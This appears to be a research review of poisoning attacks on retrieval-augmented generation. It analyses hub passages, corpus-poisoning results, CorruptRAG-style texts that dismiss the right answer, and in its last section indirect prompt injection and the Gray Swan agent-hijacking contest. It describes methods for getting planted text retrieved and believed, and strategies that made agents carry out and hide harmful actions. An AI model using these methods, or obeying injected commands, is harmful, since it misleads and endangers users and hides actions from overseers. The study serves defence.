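$$\frac1n\sum_i q_i\cdot p=\bar q\cdot p\le\lVert\bar q\rVert,\qquad \lVert\bar q\rVert^2=\frac1{n^2}\sum_{i,j}q_i\cdot q_j.$$

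The best position for a poisoned text is therefore in the direction of the average question, where its average similarity to the questions is the square root of their average similarity to one another. If the questions' average similarity to one another is 0.64, as it might be for questions about one subject, a single text can have an average similarity of 0.8 to all of them. If it is 0.04, as for questions about everything, the highest possible average is 0.2, and most questions will have enough honest texts closer than that to keep the poisoned text from being retrieved.

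Real collections contain texts that come close to this position by accident. In a space with many dimensions, some points are among the nearest neighbours of far more points than usual. Habler, Narajala and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Hubness Detector*, credit the first account of these "hubs" to Radovanović and colleagues. Other points, called anti-hubs, are hardly ever anyone's neighbours. One way to see how hubs arise is to split a text's score into two parts:

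$$q_i\cdot p=\bar q\cdot p+(q_i-\bar q)\cdot p.$$

The first part is the same for every question, so a text near the average question has an advantage on all of them. The second part is small for most texts, because in hundreds of dimensions most directions are nearly at right angles to one another, but it is large for a text that answers the question. Hubs should therefore rank highest on questions that few unpoisoned texts address.

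Zhang, Suya and colleagues (2024) compared how often deliberate and natural hubs are retrieved in *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval*. They searched 5,000 images with 25,000 captions, so the average image came first for five captions. The top natural hub came first for 102. They then altered an image slightly to move its embedding towards the average of 100 random captions, and it came first for more than 21,000. Images are easier to place than texts because an attacker can change each pixel by a tiny amount but has to replace whole words.

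Zhong and colleagues had already shown in 2023 that attackers can do something similar with text. They grouped a sample of questions by the similarity of their embeddings and wrote one 50-token passage for each group. To write each passage, they repeatedly swapped tokens to raise its average score against the group. They then added the passages to the store and tested retrieval with a separate set of questions. The table gives the percentage of these questions for which at least one planted passage reached the top 20, in the Natural Questions collection of 2.6 million passages.

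| Retriever | 1 passage | 10 passages | 50 passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 84.2 | 98.1 | 99.4 |
| Contriever, further trained on MS MARCO | 0.5 | 52.5 | 80.9 |
| ANCE | 1.0 | 14.7 | 34.3 |
| DPR, trained on several collections | 0.0 | 10.6 | 28.3 |
| DPR, trained on Natural Questions | 0.0 | 3.8 | 18.8 |

With 500 poisoned passages, all the retrievers failed on at least half the questions. Fifty passages written for Contriever on this collection also reached the top 20 for 94% of finance questions in another collection. But most of the passages were nonsense. When Zhong and colleagues made the passages open with a conspiracy claim, the attack's success rate on Contriever fell to 12% with one passage and 60% with ten.

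The result in the first row of the table became well known, but later work suggests that it is unusual. All these retrievers use the dot product, and Ben-Tov and Sharif found that passages crafted against such models often have abnormally long vectors. On Contriever, a passage written for a single question scored more than twice as high as one that repeated the question. Part of Contriever's weakness therefore comes from vector length rather than nearness, so its results are weak evidence about retrievers that use cosine similarity.

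Ben-Tov and Sharif's results fit the calculation above. For eight subjects, such as Harry Potter, they used half the known questions to write ten passages and tested on the other half. Among 8.8 million passages, at least one of the ten reached the top ten for more than half the test questions on six of the nine retrievers. When they targeted questions on all subjects, a single passage had no effect, and 100 passages reached the top ten for only 5% to 20% of questions on most retrievers. They also calculated how well an attacker would do with vectors placed exactly at the average of each group of questions, without having to find words for them. For single subjects, the real passages achieved most of what these ideal vectors did, so geometry limits this attack more than the difficulty of finding the right words does.

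Retrievers also differ in how widely they spread texts out. Ben-Tov and Sharif found that retrievers were easier to attack if they gave even two random texts a high similarity. Crowding texts together makes $\lVert\bar q\rVert$ larger, but it also brings honest texts closer to the questions, and Ben-Tov and Sharif leave open whether crowding is what makes these retrievers easier to attack.

In another test, they invented a phone brand and planted ten passages praising it. The passages never reached the top ten for questions from people choosing a phone until they were optimised, which changed their position but not their message. The brand then appeared for 76% of the test questions, about as often as the iPhone, whose keywords occur in some 115,000 passages of the same store.

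An attacker can also look for hubs in the store instead of guessing at questions. *Unsupervised Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Continuous Space for Dense Retrieval* (2025) includes an attack that uses clusters of the stored documents to decide where to put the poison. *Hub-based memory poisoning*, Root's 2026 master's thesis at the University of Massachusetts Dartmouth, applies a similar idea to an agent's memory. Root's attacker knows the type of memory and how the agent retrieves records, but can't write to the memory directly and doesn't know what users will ask. The attacker uses conversations already in the memory to find its hubs, then selects up to k conversations close to them. Root first tested the idea by placing vectors directly in the memory, which gives an upper limit, and then tested it with actual text under realistic conditions.

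Root reports that the selected conversations were retrieved for a wide range of later questions and lowered the agent's overall performance. They displaced useful records rather than supporting a particular wrong answer. In a nearest-neighbour vote, they would take up places without stating an answer. The locality prediction, that harm stays near the poisoned point, still holds literally, but a text at a hub is near many questions and can therefore affect all of them.

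Broad hubs can be detected because they turn up for unrelated questions. Habler and colleagues built a scanner that runs many sample searches and flags texts that appear too often. It caught 90% of planted hubs when it flagged 0.2% of the store, and all of them when it flagged 0.4%. Some hubs aimed at one subject escaped a scan of the whole store, but scanning subject by subject found them. Defences of this type are rare. Of the 56 defence papers that Xu and colleagues classify, only two deal with attacks on unknown future questions.

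### Keyword and hybrid search

Many systems also search by keyword. The standard method, BM25, measures how close a text is to the question by the words they share, giving more weight to rare words and discounting long texts. An attacker targeting one known question can easily score well by copying its words. In the stress test, at least one of five texts built this way reached BM25's top ten for every question in one collection and for 88% of questions in the other.

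Keyword search seems harder to poison for many questions at once. Zhong and colleagues' 50 passages for Contriever failed against BM25 on every question. So did 50 passages written specially for BM25, which ended up as one common word repeated. A text would need the rare words of every question it targeted, and the added length would lower its score. Keyword search therefore seems to prevent the kind of hub that embeddings allow. The density prediction should still hold, since a question whose words occur in few honest texts has a low threshold, but neither experiment tested this directly.

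Hybrid search combines the embedding and keyword rankings. A common formula gives a text $1/(60+r)$ points for rank $r$ in each list and adds the points. A planted text that ranks first by embedding but doesn't appear in the keyword list gets 1/61. Any unpoisoned text among the first 61 in both lists gets more. A poisoned text tuned to one ranking can therefore lose to texts that rank only moderately well in both.

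Thornton (2026), in *Semantic Chameleon*, measured this with a slightly different formula, a weighted average of the two scores. The attack needed two planted documents to appear together in the top five. On a store of 67,941 posts about computer security, this happened in 38% of 50 attacks under pure embedding search and in none under hybrid search. When Thornton optimised the documents for both scores, using a smaller sample of the posts, the rate under hybrid search rose to between 20% and 44%. Copying the whole question scores well on both measures without any optimisation, and in the stress test it defeated hybrid search on every question in one collection.

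How well the corpus covered the subject also mattered. On a sample of 2,000 Wikipedia articles, both of Thornton's documents reached the top five every time, with or without keywords. They also appeared for 92% to 100% of harmless questions, which Thornton counts as a failure because the attacker wanted them to stay hidden. Thornton attributes this to security terms standing out in a general encyclopedia. The sample contained little legitimate text on security, so the planted documents were the nearest neighbours of almost any question about it.

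### Reranking and web search

A reranker reorders the first few dozen results. One method, maximal marginal relevance, picks the most relevant text first and then marks down texts that resemble those already picked. In the stress test, it left the fraction of questions with a planted text in the top ten unchanged, at 100% and 91%. This is unsurprising, because a planted text that ranks first stays first. Ranking quality on one collection rose from 0.183 to 0.234, probably because legitimate documents replaced some near-identical copies. This kind of reranking may therefore lower the local share without keeping planted texts out of the top ten.

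Other rerankers use a neural network that reads the question and the text together. The network scores relevance directly instead of comparing embeddings, so it should rank a hub or a string of odd tokens lower. It should be less likely to do the same to a fluent false answer. Chang and colleagues tested neither rerankers nor hybrid search and list both as gaps.

A filter can also reject texts that repeat nearly all the words of the question. In the stress test, this removed the copied questions, but in one collection it also cut the ranking score on an unpoisoned store from 0.267 to 0.134, because legitimate texts that closely match a question share its words too. Poisoned texts with only four words copied from the question still got through for 78% of questions in one collection and 22% in the other.

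Web search engines use links and a site's reputation as well as closeness to the query, so two pages with the same text can rank far apart. An attacker may therefore need a well-ranked site more than text that is close to the query. Thin coverage of a topic should still help the attacker, as it apparently did in the audit of chatbots and pro-Kremlin websites described earlier. But the experiments in this section all searched fixed collections, so they didn't measure how much protection web ranking gives.

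### Agents that write their own queries

In plain RAG, the software searches with the user's question. An agent often writes its own query, so the attacker's text has to be near that query instead. Chang and colleagues tested this with an email assistant that had access to a real employee's messages from the Enron archive. They wrote ten questions the employee might ask and planted one email per question. The agent frequently reworded the question before searching, sometimes heavily.

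In three of the four tasks, an email that opened with the user's original question still reached the top five every time. In the remaining task, where the rest of the email was least similar to the question, it did so only 56% of the time with GPT-4o and 63% with GPT-4o-mini. Emails with an optimised ten-token prefix reached the top five at least 98% of the time in all four tasks. These emails were more similar to the query, so a change of wording was less likely to push them below the threshold.

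Chang and colleagues also tested rewording questions as a defence. On most collections this lowered the attack's success rate by less than ten points, and the loss disappeared when they optimised the prefix against several wordings at once. Targeting a small group of likely wordings is an easier version of targeting a subject, because different wordings of one question lie close together.

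## False answers in retrieved text and the count of votes

If a model's answer is a vote over the retrieved texts, a false answer should win once more of those texts support it than support the right one. Zou and colleagues ran the attack that most later experiments build on. For each target question, they had GPT-4 choose a wrong answer and write five texts of about 30 words supporting it. They then put the question at the front of each text. The model, Google's PaLM 2, received the five highest-ranked texts and was told to answer from them or say it didn't know.

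When an attacker planted five texts per question, about two for every million in the store, PaLM 2 gave the attacker's answer to 97% of 100 questions from Natural Questions, a collection of real Google searches. The rate was 99% on HotpotQA and 91% on MS MARCO. Across eight models and the three collections, it ranged from 88% to 99%. On Natural Questions, planted texts made up 96% of the top five results.

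Vote counting predicts this result, but so does almost any account of how models read, because the planted texts left hardly any unpoisoned text to contradict them. A better test is a variant in which the planted texts contained only the question. Vote counting predicts that such texts will hardly ever produce the attacker's answer. They filled all of the top five places, but the attacker's answer appeared for only 3% of questions on Natural Questions, 6% on HotpotQA and 2% on MS MARCO.

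In these rates, an attack counts as successful if the attacker's answer appears anywhere in the reply. When Zou and colleagues checked GPT-4's replies to Natural Questions by hand, the attack's success rate fell from 97% to 92%. In one reply, GPT-4 said the false answer was true "in an alternate universe", a phrase from the planted text, and then gave the right answer.

### Lists that mix true and false texts

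Zou and colleagues also set the number of planted texts among the five that PaLM 2 received. The last two columns of the table give the predictions of two simple rules. Under the majority rule, the answer with more votes always wins, and the column assumes that all the other texts state the right answer. Under the proportional rule, an answer's chance of winning equals its share of the votes, and the column assumes that three in ten of the other texts state the right answer and the rest state no answer.

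| Planted texts among five | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO | Majority rule | Proportional rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 54% | 44% | 0% | 45% |
| 2 | 76% | 64% | 65% | 0% | 69% |
| 3 | 84% | 78% | 84% | 100% | 83% |
| 4 | 90% | 88% | 93% | 100% | 93% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 99% | 100% | 100% |

The majority rule could explain the first two rows if many of the honest texts state no answer, but it can't explain the next two. Three planted texts out of five are a majority whatever the other two contain, yet they failed on 16% to 22% of questions, and four failed on 7% to 12%. Faulty planted texts don't explain these failures, since the planted texts worked almost every time when the list contained nothing else.

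Parametric memory could account for these failures. If the two other texts are right, a model can resist three planted texts when its prior for the right answer is worth more than one extra vote. Resisting four should be rarer, as it was, because it takes a prior worth more than three votes. The instruction to answer only from the retrieved texts probably kept the prior weak.

The proportional rule fits well, but the value of three in ten was chosen to make it fit. PaLM 2 also can't have literally picked answers at random, because the experiment used a setting that makes replies nearly deterministic. The rise is more likely gradual because questions differ in how many honest texts state the answer and how strong the prior is. Zou and colleagues didn't group the questions by margin, so their averages can't show whether the answer to each question switches sharply.

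### Longer lists

A longer list should help, because the number of planted texts stays at five while honest ones keep arriving. If a fraction ρ of the other texts states the right answer, the two sides are level when

$$5=\rho\,(k-5),\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad k=5+\frac{5}{\rho}.$$

If all the other retrieved texts are right, the planted texts lose their majority at k = 10. If 40% are right, the formula gives 17.5, so the correct texts outnumber the planted ones at k = 18. If 20% are right, the two groups tie at k = 30, and if 10% are right, they don't tie until k = 55.

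Zou and colleagues found that the attack's success rate was high for k up to five and fell as k rose further. Under a plain majority vote, it would not fall before k = 10, because five planted texts are more than half the list up to k = 9. On HotpotQA, the success rate was still 41% at k = 50, when only one text in ten was planted. That figure is consistent with the majority rule if 41% of questions had at most four right texts among the other 45, and with the proportional rule if there were about seven right texts per question. Planting more than five texts raised the success rate at k = 50, as expected under both rules.

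In a more recent experiment, the attack success rate also rose while planted texts were a minority. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) planted one, three or five texts per question in a store of building rules. The system, LightRAG, links documents in a graph and can cite a varying number of them. With one planted text, the answer cited it every time. Increasing the number from one to five raised the planted share of citations from about 22% to 42%, and the attack succeeded more often. The number of clean citations also doubled, from about 3.5 to 7, so the planted texts appeared alongside the clean evidence rather than replacing it.

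### Attacks that use one text

By vote count, a single planted text should lose to two genuine ones, but three newer attacks regularly succeed with just one. They change the text's content rather than the number of copies.

- CorruptRAG, from Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, dismisses the right answer as outdated and presents the attacker's answer as confirmed by recent data. One version fills in a fixed template, and in the other a language model rewrites the template as ordinary prose.
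- AuthChain, from *One Shot Dominance* (2025), covers every element of the question and how the elements are related, then adds a recent date and the endorsement of a suitable institution.
- *ToxicRAG* concedes that people used to accept the right answer, invents events that overturned it, and attributes the new answer to a list of authorities.

The table shows success rates with one planted text per question and five retrieved texts. PoisonedRAG is Zou and colleagues' attack, reduced to one planted text. Ranges cover the models tested, and the AuthChain figures from *One Shot Dominance* are averages over six models.

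| Attack | Tested in | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | Zhang and colleagues | 52–69% | 60–83% | 55–69% |
| CorruptRAG, template | Zhang and colleagues | 89–97% | 84–98% | 85–94% |
| AuthChain | *One Shot Dominance* | 78% | 87% | 82% |
| PoisonedRAG | *ToxicRAG* | 30–46% | 22–46% | 34–43% |
| CorruptRAG, template | *ToxicRAG* | 47–58% | 39–49% | 28–45% |
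| AuthChain | *ToxicRAG* | 80–83% | 67–70% | 53–61% |
| ToxicRAG | *ToxicRAG* | 86–91% | 74–80% | 61–63% |

The tests aren't directly comparable. Zhang and colleagues used four GPT models and the full collections, while *ToxicRAG* used four open models with at most eight billion parameters and small samples of the collections. *ToxicRAG* ran each attack only once, on 100 questions that may have differed between attacks. Chance could therefore explain its lead of a few points over AuthChain on Natural Questions, but not its lead of more than 40 points over PoisonedRAG.

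On MS MARCO, retrieval seems to have been the main obstacle for ToxicRAG. A planted text reached the top five for only 66% of questions, and the attack succeeded on 61% to 63%, so the model nearly always gave the false answer once it had the text. PoisonedRAG got a planted text into the top five for 88% of questions but succeeded on fewer than half of them.

### Thin margins

One possible explanation is that the right answer often lacked a majority even before the attack. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini judge the relevance of the top five texts for 50 questions from Natural Questions, before any attack. Most questions had fewer than three relevant texts, and only a few had four. With two texts supporting the right answer and three that give no answer, the certificate for a plain vote is zero. On most of these questions, a plain vote therefore has no guarantee against one planted text,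 even if the votes are counted perfectly.

In *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) assembled 17 unpoisoned lists with strong agreement from HotpotQA and MS MARCO to test a detector for planted texts. In each list, at least three passages directly supported the right answer. The small number suggests that strong agreement is uncommon in these benchmarks, although they don't present it as a count of all such lists.

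*ToxicRAG* had even thinner margins, because its store held only 115 to 127 clean passages for 100 questions from Natural Questions, little more than one relevant passage per question. A planted text therefore competed with roughly one relevant clean passage. Planted texts of all kinds filled 45% to 47% of the top five, so texts planted for other questions took some of the remaining places.

HotpotQA is also vulnerable because its questions combine facts from different articles, so a genuine passage often contains only part of what the model needs. A planted text that states the whole answer may be the only complete one retrieved. This could be why AuthChain, which deliberately builds such a text, did best on HotpotQA in its own paper.

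Thin margins can explain why one ordinary false text succeeds about half the time, but not why some attacks do better than others. Zhang and colleagues tested CorruptRAG and the one-text version of PoisonedRAG with the same collections, retriever and models, and CorruptRAG's template version did 28 to 37 points better on Natural Questions. Closeness to the question can't explain the gap either, because both attacks begin with the exact question and both reached the top five at least 98% of the time.

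*One Shot Dominance* describes an ordinary planted text that failed to change a model's answer. The correct answer was Kosovo, and the planted text replaced it with Nagorno-Karabakh. The paper attributes the failure to several retrieved documents that mentioned Kosovo and to the model's own knowledge, which matched them. Both would count as votes for Kosovo.

### When one text accounts for the others

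The other explanation is that the planted text changes how much the honest texts count. Suppose the shop's help page and terms of sale give a return period of 30 days, and a planted post claims that the period was 30 days until last month and is now 90. A reader who assumes that each text was true when written can accept all three by concluding that the period is now 90 days. Ten more pages that give 30 days wouldn't change this, because the reader could treat them as out of date too. If the post gave 90 days without mentioning a change, the reader would have to choose between it and the honest texts.

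This reading is an inference, but it fits what the successful attacks have in common. CorruptRAG and ToxicRAG both mention the right answer and give a reason to disregard it, and ToxicRAG, which gives the fuller reason, did better in the direct comparison. *When Text and Numbers Disagree* (2026) also found that models follow signs of recency more consistently than explicit information about a source's reliability. Retrieved passages often carry no date, so a planted text that claims to be new may be the only one with any sign of recency.

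CorruptRAG's advantage doesn't seem to come from a disguised command. When Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini to flag texts that contain explicit instructions, it flagged 83% to 96% of planted commands but at most 10% of CorruptRAG's texts. Telling GPT-4-turbo to ignore instructions in the retrieved text also barely changed CorruptRAG's success on Natural Questions.

### Adding right answers to the list

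An experiment can separate the two explanations by varying only the number of honest texts that state the right answer and the wording of the planted text. The model would read one planted text alongside zero, one, two or more honest texts. One version of the planted text would only assert the false answer, and the other would also dismiss the right one. Both versions would have the same length and the same similarity to the question. If only the margin matters, both should stop working at the same number of honest texts. If dismissing the right answer weakens the honest texts, the second version should keep working against many more of them.

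Zhang and colleagues ran a similar experiment to test defences. For each question, they had GPT-4o-mini write five texts that state the right answer, added these to the store, and raised k from five to ten. GPT-4o-mini was also the answering model.

| Collection | PoisonedRAG, one text | CorruptRAG, template | CorruptRAG, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 69% → 14% | 97% → 80% | 95% → 81% |
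| HotpotQA | 83% → 1% | 98% → 74% | 97% → 74% |
| MS MARCO | 69% → 17% | 92% → 72% | 96% → 77% |

Both explanations are right, but for different attacks. The ordinary false text depended on a close vote and mostly failed once five texts clearly stated the truth. Its sharp drop in success on HotpotQA is consistent with the original passages there having stated the right answer incompletely. CorruptRAG's texts still produced the false answer against five correct texts on about three-quarters of the questions. A rule that gives each text one vote can't explain this result. A similarity-weighted vote could explain it only if CorruptRAG's texts were much closer to the question than PoisonedRAG's, even though both begin with the question.

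The experiment changed the number of right texts and the length of the list at the same time. The length probably made little difference for CorruptRAG, because its success stayed about the same when Zhang and colleagues raised k from 5 to 30 without adding right answers. They didn't report the same check for PoisonedRAG.

The experiment also can't reveal how a CorruptRAG text gains its extra influence. Suppose it carries $v$ votes of its own and multiplies the weight of each text that states the dismissed answer by $\gamma$. Against $r$ right texts, it wins when

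$$v>\gamma r.$$

Only the ratio $v/\gamma$ matters, so a text worth six votes has the same effect as one that cuts each rival to a sixth of a vote. Planting a text that dismisses an answer none of the honest texts give would distinguish the two explanations. If CorruptRAG works because it sounds recent or confident, this text should succeed as often as one that dismisses the honest texts' answer. If CorruptRAG works by discounting rivals, this text should do no better than a plain false claim.

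Zhang and colleagues came closest to this test when they deleted single words such as "outdated" or "latest" from the template. The attack's success rate on Natural Questions stayed between 91% and 94%. But each deletion left most of the dismissal in place, so the result shows only that the attack doesn't depend on a single keyword.

### Repeated texts and named sources

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) asked whether models count texts or the sources behind them. They gave 13 open models conflicting tables about invented people, places and products, so the models couldn't rely on what they had learned in training. Each model had to choose between the two answers, and the researchers measured how its probabilities shifted when they attributed the tables to different sources.

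When there was one table on each side, most models favoured governments, then newspapers, and placed private individuals and social media users last. A vote would fit this result only if it weighted each text by its source as well as its similarity. This preference may also help explain AuthChain's invented endorsements.

Repetition overturned the preference. Schuster and colleagues set two tables from social media users against one from a government source, in three arrangements.

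| How the social media side appeared | Average shift in preference (points) | Which side models favoured |
|---|---|---|
| Two identical tables from two users | 33.9 | Social media |
| Two identical tables from the same user | 30.0 | Social media |
| One table naming both users | 6.2 | Government |

The second user's support had little effect unless it came as a second table, and a second table had almost as much effect when it came from the same user. So the models responded to the number of texts, as the vote predicts, and very little to whether the texts were independent. They behaved more like a kernel average, in which an exact copy adds its full weight, than like Wu and Cao's construction, in which two identical texts together add only one vote.

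An attacker who can't write a convincing dismissal can therefore still gain by repeating the same claim. When Schuster and colleagues told the models to consider credibility and ignore repetition, the effect weakened but usually didn't disappear. They tested forced choices without written reasoning, so a model that explains its answer might handle copies differently.

### Nearness to the question

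The softmax calculation predicts that a planted text closer to the question will count for much more. None of these experiments changed a text's similarity to the question while keeping its message and the rest of the list the same, but several results suggest that similarity, as the retriever measures it, has little effect once a text is in the prompt.

In their white-box attack, Zou and colleagues choose the opening words of the planted text to maximise its similarity to the question. With one planted text among five, this attack succeeded slightly less often than simply copying the question on all three collections. On Natural Questions, for instance, it succeeded 40% of the time, against 48% for the copy. Zou and colleagues suspect that the optimisation slightly damages the text's meaning, and that a copy of the question may also make the model more likely to give the false answer.

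Word order had a larger effect. When Zhang and colleagues moved the question from the start to the end of CorruptRAG's template, the text reached the top five just as often on Natural Questions, but the attack's success rate fell from 97% to 78%. *ToxicRAG* likewise found no link between rank and success. On Natural Questions, a planted text ranked first for 90% of questions under PoisonedRAG and 47% under ToxicRAG, but ToxicRAG succeeded at least about twice as often. The ranking figures include texts planted for other questions, so they only roughly indicate how close each attack's own text came.

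### Larger stores and narrower topics

Zou and colleagues repeated the attack on a chatbot that searched 21 million passages from Wikipedia. With the same target questions and five planted texts per question, the attack succeeded 95% of the time on Natural Questions, 100% on HotpotQA and 94% on MS MARCO. The success rate on Natural Questions fell by only two percentage points, although the store was about eight times as large as the original one for that dataset.

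Collection size did matter in *SilentRetrieval* (2026), which held the number of planted documents at 3,452 while adding clean ones. Both the rate at which planted documents reached the top ten and the attack success rate declined overall, which the paper attributes to greater competition. This is compatible with the prediction about local share if the added documents included more honest texts near each question.

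Planted documents can be a tiny share of the whole store but a much larger share of the documents on one topic. *ImportSnare* (2025) attacks assistants that write code from retrieved documentation and steers them towards a software package the attacker has chosen. When the target was matplotlib, a popular plotting library, the attack's success with DeepSeek-V3 began to rise once planted documents exceeded 3% of those that mention the library, or 0.01% of the store. That 3% is far from a majority, but the planted documents were optimised to rank highly, so their share of the retrieved list would have been larger.

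Planted texts had little effect on other questions. Zou and colleagues tested 1,000 untargeted questions. Planted texts reached the top five for 0.3% of them and changed none of the answers. In the white-box version, they reached the top five for 0.9% and changed 0.4% of the answers. In the building-rules experiment, where the questions probably lie closer together, accuracy on untargeted questions fell by four points with five planted texts per target, which was within the range expected by chance.

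### Agents that search for themselves

In all the attacks so far, the model received a fixed list of texts. Zou and colleagues also tested an agent built with ReAct, a framework in which the model alternates between written reasoning and searches. Five planted texts per question succeeded on 72% of questions from Natural Questions, 58% from HotpotQA and 52% from MS MARCO, well below the rates for simple retrieval. An agent that writes several queries may miss some of the planted texts and find more genuine ones, although Zou and colleagues don't say which caused the drop.

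Salesforce's *Poisoning the Well* tested OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B, open models that reason before they answer. It used 641 questions from BrowseComp, a set of difficult questions that usually take many searches to answer. When Salesforce inserted one planted document directly into the search results, the agents gave exactly the attacker's answer about 80% of the time. Inserting it in the fifth search instead of the first made little difference.

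The agents rarely found the right answer even without an attack, so the false answer had few correct votes to outnumber. But the larger model had answered 21.9% of questions correctly on clean documents, and its accuracy fell to nearly zero when it received the planted document early. Its accuracy was slightly higher when the document arrived in the fourth or fifth search, perhaps because the model had already read some clean text.

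The agents also searched much less after reading the planted document, and reported more confidence in their answers. Salesforce describes this as a switch from looking for information to verifying the document. The agents often kept the false answer even when they found nothing to support it. This differs from a vote over a fixed list because the planted text influences which other texts the agent reads, so the agent can settle on the false answer before it reads the genuine ones.

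When the agents had to find the document themselves among more than 100,000 clean ones, the success rate with the larger model fell to 22.9%. If the document succeeds about 80% of the time once an agent reads it, the agents found it on fewer than a third of the questions. Salesforce also tried three documents per question, each supporting the false answer on only one of the facts the question asks about. These succeeded 18.5% of the time, less often than the single document, which supported the false answer on all of them.

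Models also differ in how they handle conflicting evidence. *Needle-in-RAG* (2026) compared six models under five attacks. On Natural Questions, open models such as Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 frequently repeated the planted answer, while GPT-4o-mini abstained more often. A vote could describe models like GPT-4o-mini only if it had a rule for leaving a question unanswered.

The success rates in this section come from models released in 2025 or earlier, and most concern short factual questions. Chen, He and colleagues (2025), in *MIRAGE*, argue that the texts in such benchmarks don't resemble the long, dense documents in many working systems. They built a harder test from medical, financial and news material, in which the attacker can plant one document and doesn't know the questions. A frontier model of late 2026 might be better at spotting an unsupported claim that the facts have changed, but it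 would face the same problem when the claim is plausible and the genuine texts are old.

### The predictions against the results

| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| The local share determines success, and the share in the whole store doesn't. | Mostly supported. Success barely changed in a store of 21 million texts. It fell in *SilentRetrieval* as the store grew, probably because more honest texts competed for the same places. |
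| Thinly covered topics are the cheapest to poison. | Supported for ordinary false claims. After Zhang and colleagues added five right answers and lengthened the list, one-text success fell from 69–83% to 1–17%. CorruptRAG still succeeded on 72–81% of questions. |
| Success switches on at a margin. | Not visible in the averages. Success rose gradually with the number of planted texts, and three out of five failed on 16–22% of questions. |
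| Closer poison needs exponentially fewer copies. | No support so far. Texts optimised for similarity did slightly worse, and wording mattered more than rank, but no experiment varied similarity alone. |
| Harm stays near the poisoned point, and a text without an answer does none. | Largely supported. Planted texts changed at most 0.4% of untargeted answers in Zou and colleagues' tests, and texts that contained only the question produced the attacker's answer 2–6% of the time. |

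## Commands hidden in retrieved text

The planted texts in the last section gave wrong answers to the user's question. A planted text can instead contain a command to do something else. Suppose the agent retrieves a forum post for the laptop question, and the post contains a command to send the customer's order history to an outside address. The post gives no return period, so it adds no vote for 30 days or 90. The honest texts can't outvote it, because none of them is about where to send order histories.

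A command in retrieved text tells the model which task to do, unlike a label in nearest-neighbour prediction, which gives the answer to a similar case. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) defines an injection as text that specifies a task different from the user's, with a separate check for whether the agent completed each task. An agent can complete both in one run, for example by giving the right return period and also sending the data, but a nearest-neighbour vote can select only one of two rival answers.

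*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) traces this kind of attack, indirect prompt injection, to a 2023 paper by Greshake and colleagues, who demonstrated data theft in deployed systems. The attacker is the user in the older, direct form, but in the indirect form the user is honest, so an agent that protects itself by refusing to work still fails the user.

### A vote and a switch

We can describe an agent that faces both kinds of planted text with a model in two parts. One part is the vote over the retrieved texts. The other is a switch, $z$, which is 1 if the model takes up the attacker's task and 0 if it doesn't:

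$$\text{output}=\begin{cases}\text{the answer with the most votes} & \text{if } z=0,\\ \text{what the command asks for, with or without that answer} & \text{if } z=1.\end{cases}$$

Suppose the prompt contains m commands, and command $i$ turns the switch on with probability $h_i$, independently of the others. Then

$$\Pr(z=1)=1-\prod_{i=1}^{m}(1-h_i).$$

The votes don't appear in this formula. Jia and colleagues' certificate guarantees that a few poisoned texts can't change which answer has the most votes, but it puts no limit on $z$. A unanimous vote of 5,000 neighbours survives 2,499 poisoned ones, yet a single command with $h=1$ takes over the agent. If $h=0$ for every command, an attacker could fill the prompt with commands and the agent would carry out none of them. Because $h$ can take any value whatever the votes are, we can't work out from the margin alone how likely the attack is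 to succeed.

The formula doesn't require a language model to contain two separate mechanisms, and it doesn't specify what $h$ depends on. If $h$ fell as honest texts were added, some limit based on counting might apply after all. A command has no effect unless it reaches the prompt, so the earlier results on retrieval still apply.

### A competition to hijack agents

The largest body of evidence on hidden commands comes from a public contest run by the security company Gray Swan, with sponsors that included AI developers and the UK AI Security Institute. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times.

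Each of the 41 scenarios began with a prepared conversation in which an agent was doing an ordinary job, such as checking a user's email for urgent messages. Attackers controlled one fixed slot in the outside data, such as the body of a marketing email. They could read the conversation, knew which harmful action they had to cause, and could try again after seeing the agent's response. The agent had a single turn, in which it could make several tool calls. Real attackers usually know much less, so Dziemian and colleagues treat the results as an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to attacks that must work in one turn.

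The attack also had to stay hidden. In most scenarios, a program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a language model then judged whether the agent's final reply revealed the attack. In the email scenario, a successful attack made the agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of an otherwise normal summary, so the user would have had no reason to look further.

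The share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attempts by beginners, early drafts, and attacks that the agent carried out but then revealed all count as failures. Gemini took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and hid it in roughly half of those. Despite these low rates per attempt, Opus 4.5 failed at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main contest, and Gemini did in all 37.

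Dziemian and colleagues sorted the attempts into 27 strategies. The most successful, fabricating reasoning that looked like the agent's own, worked 4.3% of the time. Telling the agent to suspend its safety checks worked 4.1% of the time, and promising rewards or threatening penalties worked 4.0% of the time. They also found five templates that worked in several scenarios with only small edits. The most widely successful template presented the exchange as a simulation and worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. A single participant wrote all 63 successful versions of it.

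### Count, locality and closeness

The vote account predicts that several honest texts should outweigh one hostile text. In the contest, every successful attack came from a single slot in a longer conversation. No honest text in that conversation contradicted the command, so strictly these results don't test the prediction.

The locality prediction fits the results less well. Under nearest-neighbour inference, harm should stay near the poisoned point, and a text that states no answer should do no harm. But nearly the same text worked in scenarios as different as home automation and code review, so most of its wording can't have depended on the subject. The only locality left is that the agent has to read the text before it can obey it. The contest guaranteed this by placing the text in front of the agent, so it didn't test whether a command planted for one task would spread to others.

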